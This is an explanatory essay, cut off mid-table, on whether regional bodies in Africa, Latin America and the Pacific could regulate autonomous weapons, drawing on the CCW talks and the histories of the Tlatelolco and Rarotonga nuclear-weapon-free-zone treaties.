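# Can Regional Organizations Lead Arms Control on Autonomous Weapons? Africa, Latin America and the Pacific

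## Autonomous weapons, the deadlock in Geneva and the powers of regional organizations

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Governments have discussed how to regulate such weapons since 2014, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 parties. They have not agreed on any binding rules. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years, without deciding whether the result will be legally binding. Many states in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the Pacific want a treaty sooner, and all three regions have already banned nuclear weapons from their territory. A regional body might therefore adopt binding limits on autonomous weapons before the rest of the world does.

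### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Israeli-made Harpy, sold for decades, is a clear example of an autonomous weapon. It is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensors find a target and destroys itself in the strike. A crew launches it towards a place where they expect enemy air defences. Its software compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored list of hostile radar types, and when one matches, the aircraft dives into the source. The crew chooses the area and the type of target, but nobody chooses the particular radar or the moment of the strike.

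A remotely piloted drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper is not autonomous, because its crew, who may sit thousands of kilometres away, watch the video, pick the target and fire the missile. Some of the small attack drones in the war in Ukraine are harder to classify. Their software holds a lock on a target for the last few hundred metres, so that jamming cannot break off the attack. A pilot has already marked that target, which keeps these drones outside most definitions of autonomous weapons, but a software change could remove the pilot's part without altering the aircraft.

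The CCW's expert group agreed on a working description of autonomous weapons in September 2026, with the support of nearly 130 countries, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report on the official documents, it covers combinations of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention and can cause death. It excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack fixes the specific target and the timing. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons more simply in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, and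 the Harpy meets both definitions.

Most supporters of a treaty want it to require meaningful human control, the standard that people must understand, direct and be able to stop a weapon's use of force. No treaty defines the phrase yet, and there are competing terms. The expert group's drafts used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) discusses both terms. "Context-appropriate" gives each military more room to decide how much control a given situation needs.

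Under the proposal with the widest support, states would ban the autonomous weapons they consider unacceptable in any circumstances and restrict the rest. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC want the ban to cover weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that target human beings, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Every other autonomous weapon would stay legal within limits on the kinds of target and the area, duration and scale of an attack, and a person would have to be able to intervene.

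Under such a scheme the Harpy would probably be restricted rather than banned, because its target is a military object and its behaviour is fairly easy to describe in advance. But a radar can stand next to a hospital, and the longer the Harpy circles and the wider the area it covers, the less its operators know about what surrounds the radar it hits. Limits on time and place address this problem. The boundaries of both bans are also hard to draw. A tank has people inside it, so a ban on targeting people has to depend on whether the sensors look for a human shape or a vehicle. A ban on unpredictable weapons needs a test of how much uncertainty is too much.

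### Consensus in Geneva, 2014 to 2026

The CCW is a framework treaty. The parent treaty contains general provisions, and each set of weapon rules is in a separate protocol that a party may accept or decline. There were five protocols in 2005 (UN News, *Experts wrap up Geneva session on inhumane weapons treaty*, 2005). Supporters of a new protocol often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned those weapons before any army had used them and had 111 parties by May 2026. The most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

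The long gap is partly due to the parties deciding by consensus, which means that a decision passes if nobody objects. A state that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent, but one open objection stops it, even if the other 127 parties want it. This rests as much on habit as on law. The UN record of the Second Review Conference includes a statement affirming that the parties had always worked by consensus and had never taken a decision by vote. Calling for a vote today would break with more than four decades of practice and risk driving out the countries whose weapons matter most.

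The parties took up autonomous weapons slowly. In 2013 they agreed to hold informal meetings of experts, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, followed and produced 11 guiding principles. At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, Switzerland (2021), speaking for 16 states including Brazil, Chile, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, said that the group's latest work had "disappointed us deeply". The conference gave the group a new mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the group's report (UN, 2022).

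In 2023 the parties asked for something more specific, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). The Dutch chair of the group then kept a running draft. In the December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the heading makes every formulation provisional, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project.

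The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, it sets out measures for keeping autonomous weapons within international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits the means of warfare. Under these measures, states should operate the weapons under responsible human command, limit the scale, targets, duration and area of operations, and be able to stop them where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and people's tendency to trust machines too readily, and responsibility for an attack can never pass to a machine. The ICRC complained that the experts had only restated general principles and had not agreed on any prohibitions. A ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was dropped from the final text.

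### The majority and the major powers

In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, each member has a vote and a majority can pass a resolution, but resolutions are only recommendations. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In its 2025 resolution, it asked the CCW's parties to finish the expert text "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee, in which every member state sits, went further and called on them to "advance to negotiations", by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions.

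The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against the resolution, while China and two African states abstained. The United States had supported the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but reversed its position. Most countries voted in favour, but none of the three with the largest military AI programmes did.

The 163 votes overstate the support for a treaty, since the committee asked for negotiations on "an instrument", which could also mean voluntary guidelines. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that by early September, 130 states had expressed general support for a binding instrument, and 76 were ready to negotiate one on the basis of the expert text. Of those 76, 70 are parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. The count comes from a monitoring project linked to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, so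 a sceptic might subtract a few states. Even then, negotiations would probably have begun in a body that decided by vote.

The major powers object for different reasons. The United States set out its case in a working paper of 4 November 2026, summarized by 日本時事新聞. It wants a non-binding document because governments can apply one without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and tactics change. It also argues that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. Russia says that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. It also relies heavily on procedure. JURIST notes that in an earlier working paper, Russia argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

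China told the expert group in 2018 that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. In a paper from the same year, it listed the features of such weapons, including that nobody could stop them once they had started and that they could learn and expand their functions beyond what people expected. That definition excludes almost every weapon in service, including the Harpy, so a treaty that used it would require China to give up very little.

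### The Seventh Review Conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with several rival mandates on the table. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a protocol in a single year. Three of them are Latin American and one is from the Pacific. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee responsible, had offered a slower version of the same idea. 日本時事新聞 compares these with the American proposal and the final decision:

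| Text | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference went badly from its first day. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, or agreed on the opening part of a final declaration. The official document does not say who was responsible. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, blames Russia for the missing agenda and gives the most detailed account of the closed meetings that followed. He works for Lex International, a legal group that campaigns for a treaty, and parts of his account rest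 on what delegates said in the corridors.

By his account, a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028 early in the week, but by Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the text called for a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain. This became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption in favour of a protocol. The presumption was later removed. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still told the experts to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly refused both phrases, and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three both phrases had been removed, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

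Other accounts agree on the outcome but spread the blame more widely. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) relays a Swiss news summary that names only the United States as an opponent. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from both the United States and Russia. Washington had proposed a non-binding text from the start, so Moscow's refusal of one verb may have spared the United States from having to object itself.

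Under the mandate, the experts will meet for ten days in 2027 and ten in 2028. They are to work out how humanitarian law applies to these weapons, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs further development. Their 2028 report will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

Opinions differ on how much this is worth. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though she granted that the glass might be half empty. The mandate has advanced in one respect, since the experts' task has moved from the elements of an instrument to the instrument itself. But the verb "elaborate" was already in the 2021 mandate, which produced no rule. The experts must also adopt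 their report by consensus, and the parties must then act on it by consensus, so any one state can block a binding protocol at either stage. Unless the United States and Russia change their positions, a protocol in 2028 looks unlikely.

### What a regional organization can do in law

Løvold concludes that states serious about the problem will have to pursue rules outside the CCW. One option is a global treaty that willing states negotiate elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Another is a regional rule, which requires fewer governments to agree. None of the major powers is a member of the African Union, the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) or the Pacific Islands Forum. The Organization of American States is a harder case because the United States is a member and the organization, like the CCW, usually works by consensus.

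Article 52 of the UN Charter allows regional bodies to deal with matters of peace and security that suit regional action. Under Article 53, they may not take enforcement action without authorization from the Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China each hold a veto. A region can therefore write rules for itself, but without that authorization it cannot lawfully use force to impose them on states outside it.

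A declaration is the easiest measure for a regional organization to adopt. In the Freetown Communiqué of 2024, for example, West African states supported negotiations on binding prohibitions and restrictions, according to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026). A declaration commits governments politically and gives their diplomats a common position, but it creates no legal duty.

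A regional organization can also host treaty negotiations, supplying the meeting place, the secretariat and often the first draft. But the treaty binds only the states that ratify it, even if others voted for the text at a summit, and it usually needs a minimum number of ratifications before it takes effect.

Some organizations can go further and bind their members by decision, without a new treaty, if the members agreed to this when they founded or reformed the body. In the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), the heads of state can adopt supplementary acts that bind every member. Decisions of CARICOM's heads of government also bind its members, although most members must still pass national laws to give those decisions effect at home. Members of the African Union have agreed to accept and carry out the decisions of its Peace and Security Council, a 15-member body that deals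 with conflicts. The Pacific Islands Forum has no comparable power, and its leaders work through agreed communiqués.

These powers are weaker in practice than on paper. No regional body has used one to ban a type of weapon outright, and a government that dislikes a decision can delay carrying it out or leave the organization. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025. A treaty is probably the stronger choice for a rule on weapons, because each parliament or government has to accept it formally and because it can set up inspections and a complaints procedure.

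### Why outsiders have to consent

Whichever route a region takes, its rule binds only its own states. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not joined it unless that state consents. Article 35 requires the state to accept an obligation expressly and in writing.

The International Court of Justice applied the same principle in 1969, in a dispute over the North Sea seabed. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to hold West Germany to a method for drawing boundaries in a 1958 convention that West Germany had signed but never ratified. The court refused, and also rejected the argument that the method had become customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. It said that customary law required extensive and nearly uniform practice among states, including those whose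 interests the rule specially affected. For autonomous weapons, those would surely include the countries that build them. A regional treaty could help a custom to form, but not quickly, and hardly against the steady objection of the United States and Russia.

A region has some power over outsiders without their consent, because each of its states controls its own territory. A government can refuse to host a foreign base, to let foreign troops bring in certain weapons, or to allow tests on its soil. That power mostly ends at the edge of its territorial waters, 12 nautical miles from the coast, so it would not apply to a warship on the high seas.

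To bind states outside the region, a regional treaty can include a protocol for them to sign. Unlike a CCW protocol, which sets weapon rules for the convention's own parties, this is an attached agreement through which outside states accept obligations towards the treaty. A state that ratifies it gives the written consent that the Vienna Convention requires, while a state that declines takes on no obligations.

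The most valuable thing a protocol can contain is a negative security assurance, a promise not to use or threaten to use a weapon against states that have renounced it. In April 1995 all five nuclear-weapon states gave such assurances in unilateral statements, which most governments treat as political promises that a later leader could withdraw. Some have also given legally binding assurances by ratifying protocols to regional treaties.

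A similar assurance for autonomous weapons would be a promise by an outside state never to use them against members of the region. This would be harder to check than the nuclear promise, because a nuclear explosion would be obvious, while the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person or software chose the target.

Can a group of African, Latin American and Caribbean, or Pacific states agree on a definition of autonomous weapons and bind themselves to limits before a global treaty exists? If so, would the United States, China or Russia accept any obligation towards them, or change how they build, sell or use the weapons? Latin America was the first inhabited region to face both questions over nuclear weapons, in 1967.

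## Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone: the Treaty of Tlatelolco

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two powers came close to war. The rest of Latin America had no say, although a war might well have reached it. According to Rodriguez's *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968*, Soviet plans targeted Mexican cities on the border and inland to stop help from reaching the United States.

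Serrano's *Common Security in Latin America* (1992) starts the history of the idea of a region without nuclear weapons with a Costa Rican plan of 1958. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made the idea more urgent. Brazil proposed a zone, and on 29 April 1963 the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico announced they were ready to sign a regional agreement not to make, store or test nuclear weapons or their launchers. The UN General Assembly welcomed the plan that November.

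Mexico then did most of the diplomatic work, led by Alfonso García Robles. His Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *The Latin American Nuclear-Weapon Free Zone* (García Robles, 1982), describes a year of consultations and then a meeting in Mexico City in November 1964, which created a Preparatory Commission solely to draft a treaty. García Robles chaired the commission, which held four sessions in just under two years. Unusually for arms control, it finished the articles on inspection first.

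The 21 members of the treaty's preparatory commission approved the text unanimously on 12 February 1967. Two days later, 14 of them signed it at the Mexican foreign ministry, in the Tlatelolco district of the capital. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which commits most of the world's countries to do without nuclear weapons, opened for signature more than a year later. Cuba stayed away from the talks. It wanted the zone to include American bases, Puerto Rico and the Panama Canal, and it wanted Guantánamo back.

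### What the treaty bans and who checks

*Treaty of Tlatelolco* (2002), published by OPANAL, the agency that the treaty created, contains the current text. Under Article 1, members may not test, use, make or acquire nuclear weapons. They must also prevent other countries from storing, installing or deploying nuclear weapons on their territory. This ban on stationing goes further than the NPT, which did not stop the United States from keeping nuclear weapons in West Germany under American control. Another Soviet deployment like the one in Cuba would break the Treaty of Tlatelolco even if only Soviet crews handled the missiles. Article 1 does not mention transit, which left room for dispute over whether ships and aircraft carrying nuclear weapons may pass through.

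Article 5 defines a nuclear weapon as a device that can release nuclear energy "in an uncontrolled manner" and has characteristics suited to war. A missile or aircraft that carries the device does not count if the two can be separated. The five presidents had offered to give up launchers as well, but the drafters narrowed the ban, presumably because rockets and aircraft have other uses. A ban on autonomous weapons would similarly need to distinguish an ordinary drone from the software that lets it choose a target.

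OPANAL, whose name is a Spanish abbreviation for an agency to ban nuclear weapons in the region, oversees the treaty. Every member has one vote in its General Conference, which meets every two years. Decisions on inspection and the budget need two-thirds of the votes, and most others need a simple majority, so no single government can block a decision, unlike in the CCW. A council of five members and a secretary general run the agency between conferences.

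OPANAL has no inspectors of its own, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checks that nuclear material in members' reactors and laboratories stays in civilian use. Each member must open talks with the IAEA on an inspection agreement within 180 days of ratifying, and the agreement must normally take effect within another 18 months. Members also report twice a year that nothing forbidden has happened on their territory, and a member can ask, through the council, for an explanation from another member or for a special IAEA inspection. If the General Conference finds a violation that might endanger peace, it reports the case to the UN and the Organization of American States, but it cannot impose a penalty.

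Using IAEA inspectors kept the system cheap, which helped because member states did not reliably pay their contributions. *Tlatelolco Tested* (Musto, 2015), a history based on OPANAL's archives, describes a 1975 conference at which only Mexico and Venezuela were up to date with their contributions and the delegates got the date of the treaty's tenth anniversary wrong. A regional treaty on autonomous weapons could not copy this arrangement, because no international inspectorate exists for military software.

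### The waiver clause

The negotiators argued longest over when the treaty should take effect. Mexico wanted it to bind each country as soon as that country ratified. Brazil wanted to wait until everyone had joined, including the nuclear powers, because the missile crisis had shown that one country could endanger all the others. By April 1966 the commission had two rival texts and could not choose between them.

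The compromise put both ideas into one article, which was Article 28 in the 1967 text and is now Article 29. It begins with Brazil's position. The treaty takes effect for those who have ratified it when:

1. every eligible state in the region has ratified it;
2. every outside state with territory in the zone has ratified Protocol I;
3. every state with nuclear weapons has ratified Protocol II;
4. the members have concluded their inspection agreements with the IAEA.

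With these conditions alone, Cuba, France or China could have kept the treaty from ever entering into force. The treaty's next paragraph avoids this by letting any signatory waive some or all of the conditions for itself, when it ratifies or later. A state that waives all four is bound at once, along with the others that have done the same. Once eleven states, a majority of the commission's members, had waived all four, Mexico had to convene them to set up OPANAL.

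That happened in April 1969, and the General Conference first met in September. By August 1982, 22 of the 25 signatories were full members. García Robles concluded that a state can refuse to join such a zone but cannot stop willing neighbours from creating one.

The clause also suited governments that wanted credit for the treaty without its obligations. Brazil ratified in 1968 and Chile in 1974, but neither waived the conditions, so the treaty did not apply to them. Argentina signed in 1967 and did not ratify. Musto finds that Brazil used its partial membership to deflect other countries' criticism of its refusal to join the NPT. Argentina, Brazil and Chile became full members only in 1994, and Cuba in 2002, 35 years after the first signatures. Without the clause, the treaty would not have been in force at any point during those years.

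Because the treaty took effect before all four conditions were met, it at first covered only its members' own land, territorial waters and airspace. Once the conditions are met, Article 4 extends the zone far into the Atlantic and the Pacific. That larger zone was not yet in force in 1982, so the treaty did not cover those waters when British warships entered them.

### "Peaceful" nuclear explosions

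In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers were experimenting with nuclear explosives for digging canals and releasing natural gas. Argentina and Brazil wanted to keep this option. Mexico, with support from both superpowers, argued that a nuclear explosive is a bomb whatever its intended use. The Wilson Center's *Latin America's Nuclear Weapon Free Zone* (2017) describes how the negotiators settled the dispute with wording that each side could interpret in its own way.

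Article 18 allows members to set off nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, even with devices "similar to those used in nuclear weapons". They must tell OPANAL and the IAEA in advance about the device, the place, the expected force and the fallout, and must admit observers. But they must also comply with Article 5, which defines a nuclear weapon. Argentina and Brazil treated Article 18 as permission for such explosions. Mexico argued that any device that can produce a nuclear explosion is also suited to war, so it counts as a weapon under Article 5 and the treaty bans it. On this reading, Article 18 permits no explosions until someone develops a nuclear explosive that cannot be used as a weapon.

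The Netherlands still governed Suriname and the Netherlands Antilles when it signed Protocol I in 1968. It attached a statement to ensure that the same rules on peaceful explosions would apply there as in the member states, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. The label "peaceful" proved to mean little in 1974, when India applied it to its first nuclear test.

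No country in the region ever carried out a peaceful nuclear explosion. Argentina and Brazil gave up the option in a bilateral agreement in 1991, reasoning that nobody could tell a peaceful nuclear explosive from a military one. Mexico had made roughly the same argument in the 1960s. Until the 1991 agreement, Argentina and Brazil, the two countries in the region most able to build a bomb, could maintain that developing a nuclear explosive was compatible with the treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons could leave a similar loophole if it required "meaningful human control" but let each army decide what that meant.

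### The protocols and their exceptions

Two protocols extend the treaty to states outside the region. Protocol I requires countries that govern territory inside the zone to keep nuclear weapons out of that territory. Protocol II requires countries that have nuclear weapons to respect the zone, to do nothing that would help a member break the treaty, and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. No nuclear power had given a legally binding promise of that kind to a whole region before.

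The ratification dates for Protocol I come from the Dutch Treaty Database, and those for Protocol II come from NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear threats.

| State | Protocol I | Protocol II |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1969 | 1969 |
| Netherlands | 1971 | No nuclear weapons |
| United States | 1981 | 1971 |
| France | 1992 | 1974 |
| China | No territory in the zone | 1974 |
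| Soviet Union | No territory in the zone | 1979 |

Collecting every ratification took 25 years. Mexico had tried to use its place in the NPT negotiations to speed up the process. Rodriguez notes that in June 1968 García Robles advised his government not to sign the NPT that year unless the Soviet Union signed Protocol II. Mexico signed the NPT that summer anyway, and the Soviet Union did not sign Protocol II for another decade.

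The treaty does not allow reservations, which are exceptions a state makes for itself on joining. Protocol II has the same rule, although García Robles points out that Protocol I does not. Four nuclear-weapon states instead attached interpretive declarations, which state how they read their obligations, and some of these have much the same effect as a reservation. Britain declared that it might reconsider its promise if a member of the treaty committed aggression with the support of a nuclear-armed state. The American and Soviet declarations contain similar exceptions, and France kept its full right of self-defence. The United States also declared that members remained free to let ships and aircraft carrying nuclear weapons pass through, but the Soviet Union considered such transit contrary to the treaty.

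A Latin American country fighting alongside a nuclear power could therefore lose the promise's protection in one of the few situations where it would need protection. OPANAL has objected for decades. In February 2026 its members again asked France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to revise or withdraw the declarations, which the members consider contrary to the "letter and spirit" of the treaty (OPANAL, 2026). None of the four has done so. China attached no comparable exception.

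### Nuclear depth charges in the Falklands War

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory that it claims, on 2 April 1982. Britain sent a naval task force to retake them. Several of the ships had nuclear depth charges, bombs for destroying submarines, on board in case of war with the Soviet Union. Argentina accused Britain of breaking the treaty.

In July 1982, a month after the Falklands War ended, the British Foreign Office minister Douglas Hurd told the House of Commons that he knew of "no infractions of the treaty" (Hansard, 1982). Nine days later a defence minister, Viscount Trenchard, declined to say whether the task force had carried nuclear weapons. The Ministry of Defence did not admit that it had until December 2003. According to RTÉ's *Nuclear arms on Falkland ships*, the ministry said that crews had moved the weapons from ship to ship to keep them out of the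 Latin American zone.

A file later released to the National Archives gives a more complicated account. Declassified UK, an investigative news site, found in it a minute of 6 April recording "huge concern" that the enemy might sink or damage a ship carrying the weapons and that the public would find out. The Foreign Office wanted the weapons taken off the ships, but the navy refused. Unloading them at Ascension Island, on the way south, would have delayed the fleet and revealed the secret. Crews instead moved them from frigates and destroyers to the two aircraft carriers, where they were better protected. By mid-May HMS Hermes had 18, HMS Invincible 12 and the supply ship Regent one, all inside Britain's declared exclusion zone around the islands. Some of the 31 may have been inert. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's catalogue entry for *Cooper letter to Acland* mentions two surveillance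 rounds among the weapons on these ships. Sailors used these rounds to monitor wear, and they contained no nuclear material.

Whether Britain broke its obligations depends mainly on Protocol I, under which it had undertaken to keep nuclear weapons out of the Falklands and their territorial waters. Protocol II protected only full members of the treaty, and Argentina was not one. Article 3 leaves the width of territorial waters to each state's own law, and Britain at the time claimed three miles. The exclusion zone reached 200 nautical miles from the islands, so a ship could be deep inside it without entering protected waters. Declassified UK reports, citing Lawrence Freedman's official history of the campaign, that Thatcher ordered that no ship with nuclear weapons should go within three miles of the islands.

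No published document shows that any ship broke this order, so Britain probably kept to the letter of Protocol I, but the record has gaps. In response to a freedom of information request, the Ministry of Defence (2020) could not find a total for the weapons on board. Its published table of transfers gives dates and places but not the number of live rounds. Officials have also removed documents from the released file. Argentina demanded a fuller explanation after the figure of 31 appeared, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina pressures UK over deployment of nuclear weapons in Malvinas conflict* (2022).

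Argentina also complained about nuclear-powered submarines, one of which, HMS Conqueror, sank the cruiser General Belgrano. This was a weaker argument, because a submarine's reactor releases energy in a controlled way and Article 5 covers only uncontrolled release. OPANAL's secretary general accepted that the submarines were legal but thought that using them in a war went against the treaty's philosophy.

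Protocol I can fairly be credited with the three-mile rule, a real case of a regional agreement affecting how a nuclear power fought. But the rule constrained the navy very little, because the carriers had to stay well out to sea anyway, beyond easy reach of Argentine aircraft. The fear of losing a weapon explains their other movements at least as well as the treaty does.

OPANAL contributed almost nothing during the war. On 21 April its secretariat wrote that Britain had not brought nuclear weapons into the theatre of conflict. Musto could not establish how it reached that conclusion, and within weeks British carriers arrived there with the weapons on board. Argentina could not call a special session of the General Conference because it was not a full member. When the conference met in Jamaica in May 1983, the British observer replied to the Argentine complaint that at least his country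 had accepted obligations under the treaty. The United States had already written to OPANAL to press for an outcome that favoured Britain, and France also sided with Britain. The conference took note of the British denial, took note "with concern" of the Argentine allegations, and expressed concern about the submarines, but did not decide who was right.

States that join Protocol I do not have to submit the twice-yearly reports or accept the special inspections that the treaty requires of its members. When Nicaragua alleged in 1985 that the United States was stationing nuclear weapons in Puerto Rico, OPANAL, the treaty's agency, had no means of checking. Brazil complained two years later that the region had no procedure for verifying whether the nuclear powers kept their commitments.

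### Why Latin America has no nuclear weapons

All 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean now belong to the treaty, and none has ever built a nuclear weapon. Most never had a programme that could have produced one, so they gave up very little by joining. Military drones cost a tiny fraction of what a nuclear programme does, so most governments would give up more by accepting a ban on autonomous weapons.

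Argentina and Brazil are the main test of the treaty, and it did not bind either of them during the years when they might have built a bomb. Brazil's armed forces ran a secret nuclear programme from the mid-1970s. In 1983 Argentina surprised Western intelligence agencies by announcing that it could enrich uranium, which can be used for reactor fuel or weapons. OPANAL's secretary general, Héctor Gros Espiell, had lobbied both governments for years. Argentina promised the United States in 1977 that it would ratify the treaty, but did not do so for more than fifteen years.

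Argentina and Brazil improved their relations before they became full members of the Treaty of Tlatelolco. They signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, while both were still under military rule, and civilian governments later expanded that cooperation. In 1991 they created a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites, and in 1994 they became full members of the treaty. Musto does not credit OPANAL with the reconciliation, but he argues that its conferences helped by giving the two rivals a place to support each other, as Brazil did for Argentina over the Falklands in 1983. His evidence is mostly speeches and resolutions, which makes the effect hard to measure. The treaty probably made it easier for both governments to turn a decision they had already made into a lasting legal commitment, because the text and inspection rules already existed.

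The treaty's ban on stationing nuclear weapons could have mattered more than its ban on building them, since a small country can host a bomb that it could never build. No nuclear power is known to have challenged the stationing ban by trying to base weapons in a member state after 1967. The Soviet Union already had a strong reason not to try, because the United States had risked war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba.

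## The South Pacific and Southeast Asian zones: the treaties of Rarotonga and Bangkok

France began testing nuclear weapons in French Polynesia in 1966 and had carried out 193 tests there by January 1996. The early tests took place in the open air, and fallout reached Tahiti. People in the region already knew what such tests did, because the United States had used the Marshall Islands as a test site and Britain had tested in Australia and in what is now Kiribati. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973. France then promised to move its tests underground, and the court closed the case without ruling on whether the tests were lawful.

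French underground tests continued to cause anger in the region. New Zealand proposed a nuclear-free zone in 1975, but the plan lapsed when New Zealand and Australia both elected conservative governments at the end of that year. Bob Hawke's Labor government in Australia revived it in 1983. The South Pacific Forum, now the Pacific Islands Forum, approved a treaty at Rarotonga in the Cook Islands on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Four weeks earlier, French agents had sunk the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour to stop it from sailing to the test site. The treaty took effect in December 1986, and 13 states had ratified it by 2000.

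Australia was both the main sponsor of the Treaty of Rarotonga and a close military ally of the United States. It hosted an American satellite station at Pine Gap and a radio station that sent messages to American submarines. It also welcomed American warships, although the United States would not say which of them carried nuclear weapons. New Zealand took a firmer line and turned away an American destroyer in February 1985, and the United States suspended its defence commitments to New Zealand the following year. Hawke's government wanted a treaty that opposed French testing without putting Australia in the same position.

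### Visits, transit and the American alliance

Members of the Treaty of Rarotonga may not make, acquire or possess nuclear explosive devices, and must prevent other countries from stationing or testing them on their territory. The ban covers devices for any purpose, which avoids the dispute over "peaceful" explosions that troubled the Latin American treaty. The United Nations' *Treaty of Rarotonga* highlights another unusual feature, a ban on dumping radioactive waste at sea.

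The most important exception is in Article 5, which also bans stationing. In the text published by the Los Alamos Study Group, *Treaty of Rarotonga*, each member "remains free to decide for itself" whether foreign ships and aircraft may visit its ports and airfields or cross its airspace. It can also decide whether foreign ships may sail in its coastal waters, except where international law gives them a right to pass. A member can therefore close its harbours to nuclear-armed ships, but it cannot stop them from using that right to pass through its waters.

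The Treaty of Rarotonga defines stationing as storing, installing or deploying a weapon, or carrying it on land or inland waters. A warship that docks for a week with nuclear missiles on board does none of these things in the ordinary sense, so Australia could keep receiving such ships. The treaty does not limit how long a visit may last.

Critics, including the Australian scholar Michael Hamel-Green, have argued that Australian officials shaped the text to leave the alliance untouched. The treaty's omissions fit that reading, since it does not mention missile tests or the stations that pass orders to nuclear submarines. Article 4 also allows members to sell uranium to nuclear-weapon states under international safeguards, which suited Australia as an exporter. Vanuatu stayed out until 1995 because its government wanted a stronger treaty. When Barack Obama sent the treaty's protocols to the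 Senate in 2011, he made the same point in their favor, saying that they "would require no changes in U.S. law, policy, or practice", as The Progressive, an American magazine, reports.

The clause on visits also had a purpose within the region. Australia admitted American warships and New Zealand refused those with nuclear weapons, and neither would have signed a treaty that forced it to adopt the other's policy. But that explains only one of the omissions. The careful drafting did not persuade the Reagan administration, which announced in February 1987 that it would not sign the protocols.

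### Who signed the Rarotonga protocols, and when

The Treaty of Rarotonga has three protocols for outside states. Protocol 1 is for France, Britain and the United States, which govern islands in the zone, and requires them to keep nuclear weapons and tests out of those islands. Protocol 2 commits its parties not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members or those islands. Protocol 3 bans nuclear tests anywhere in the zone, including on the high seas.

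The dates below come from the United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties* and a United Nations (2015) conference document.

| State | Protocol 1: its own islands | Protocol 2: no use or threat | Protocol 3: no tests in the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | No territory in the zone | Ratified 1988 | Ratified 1988 |
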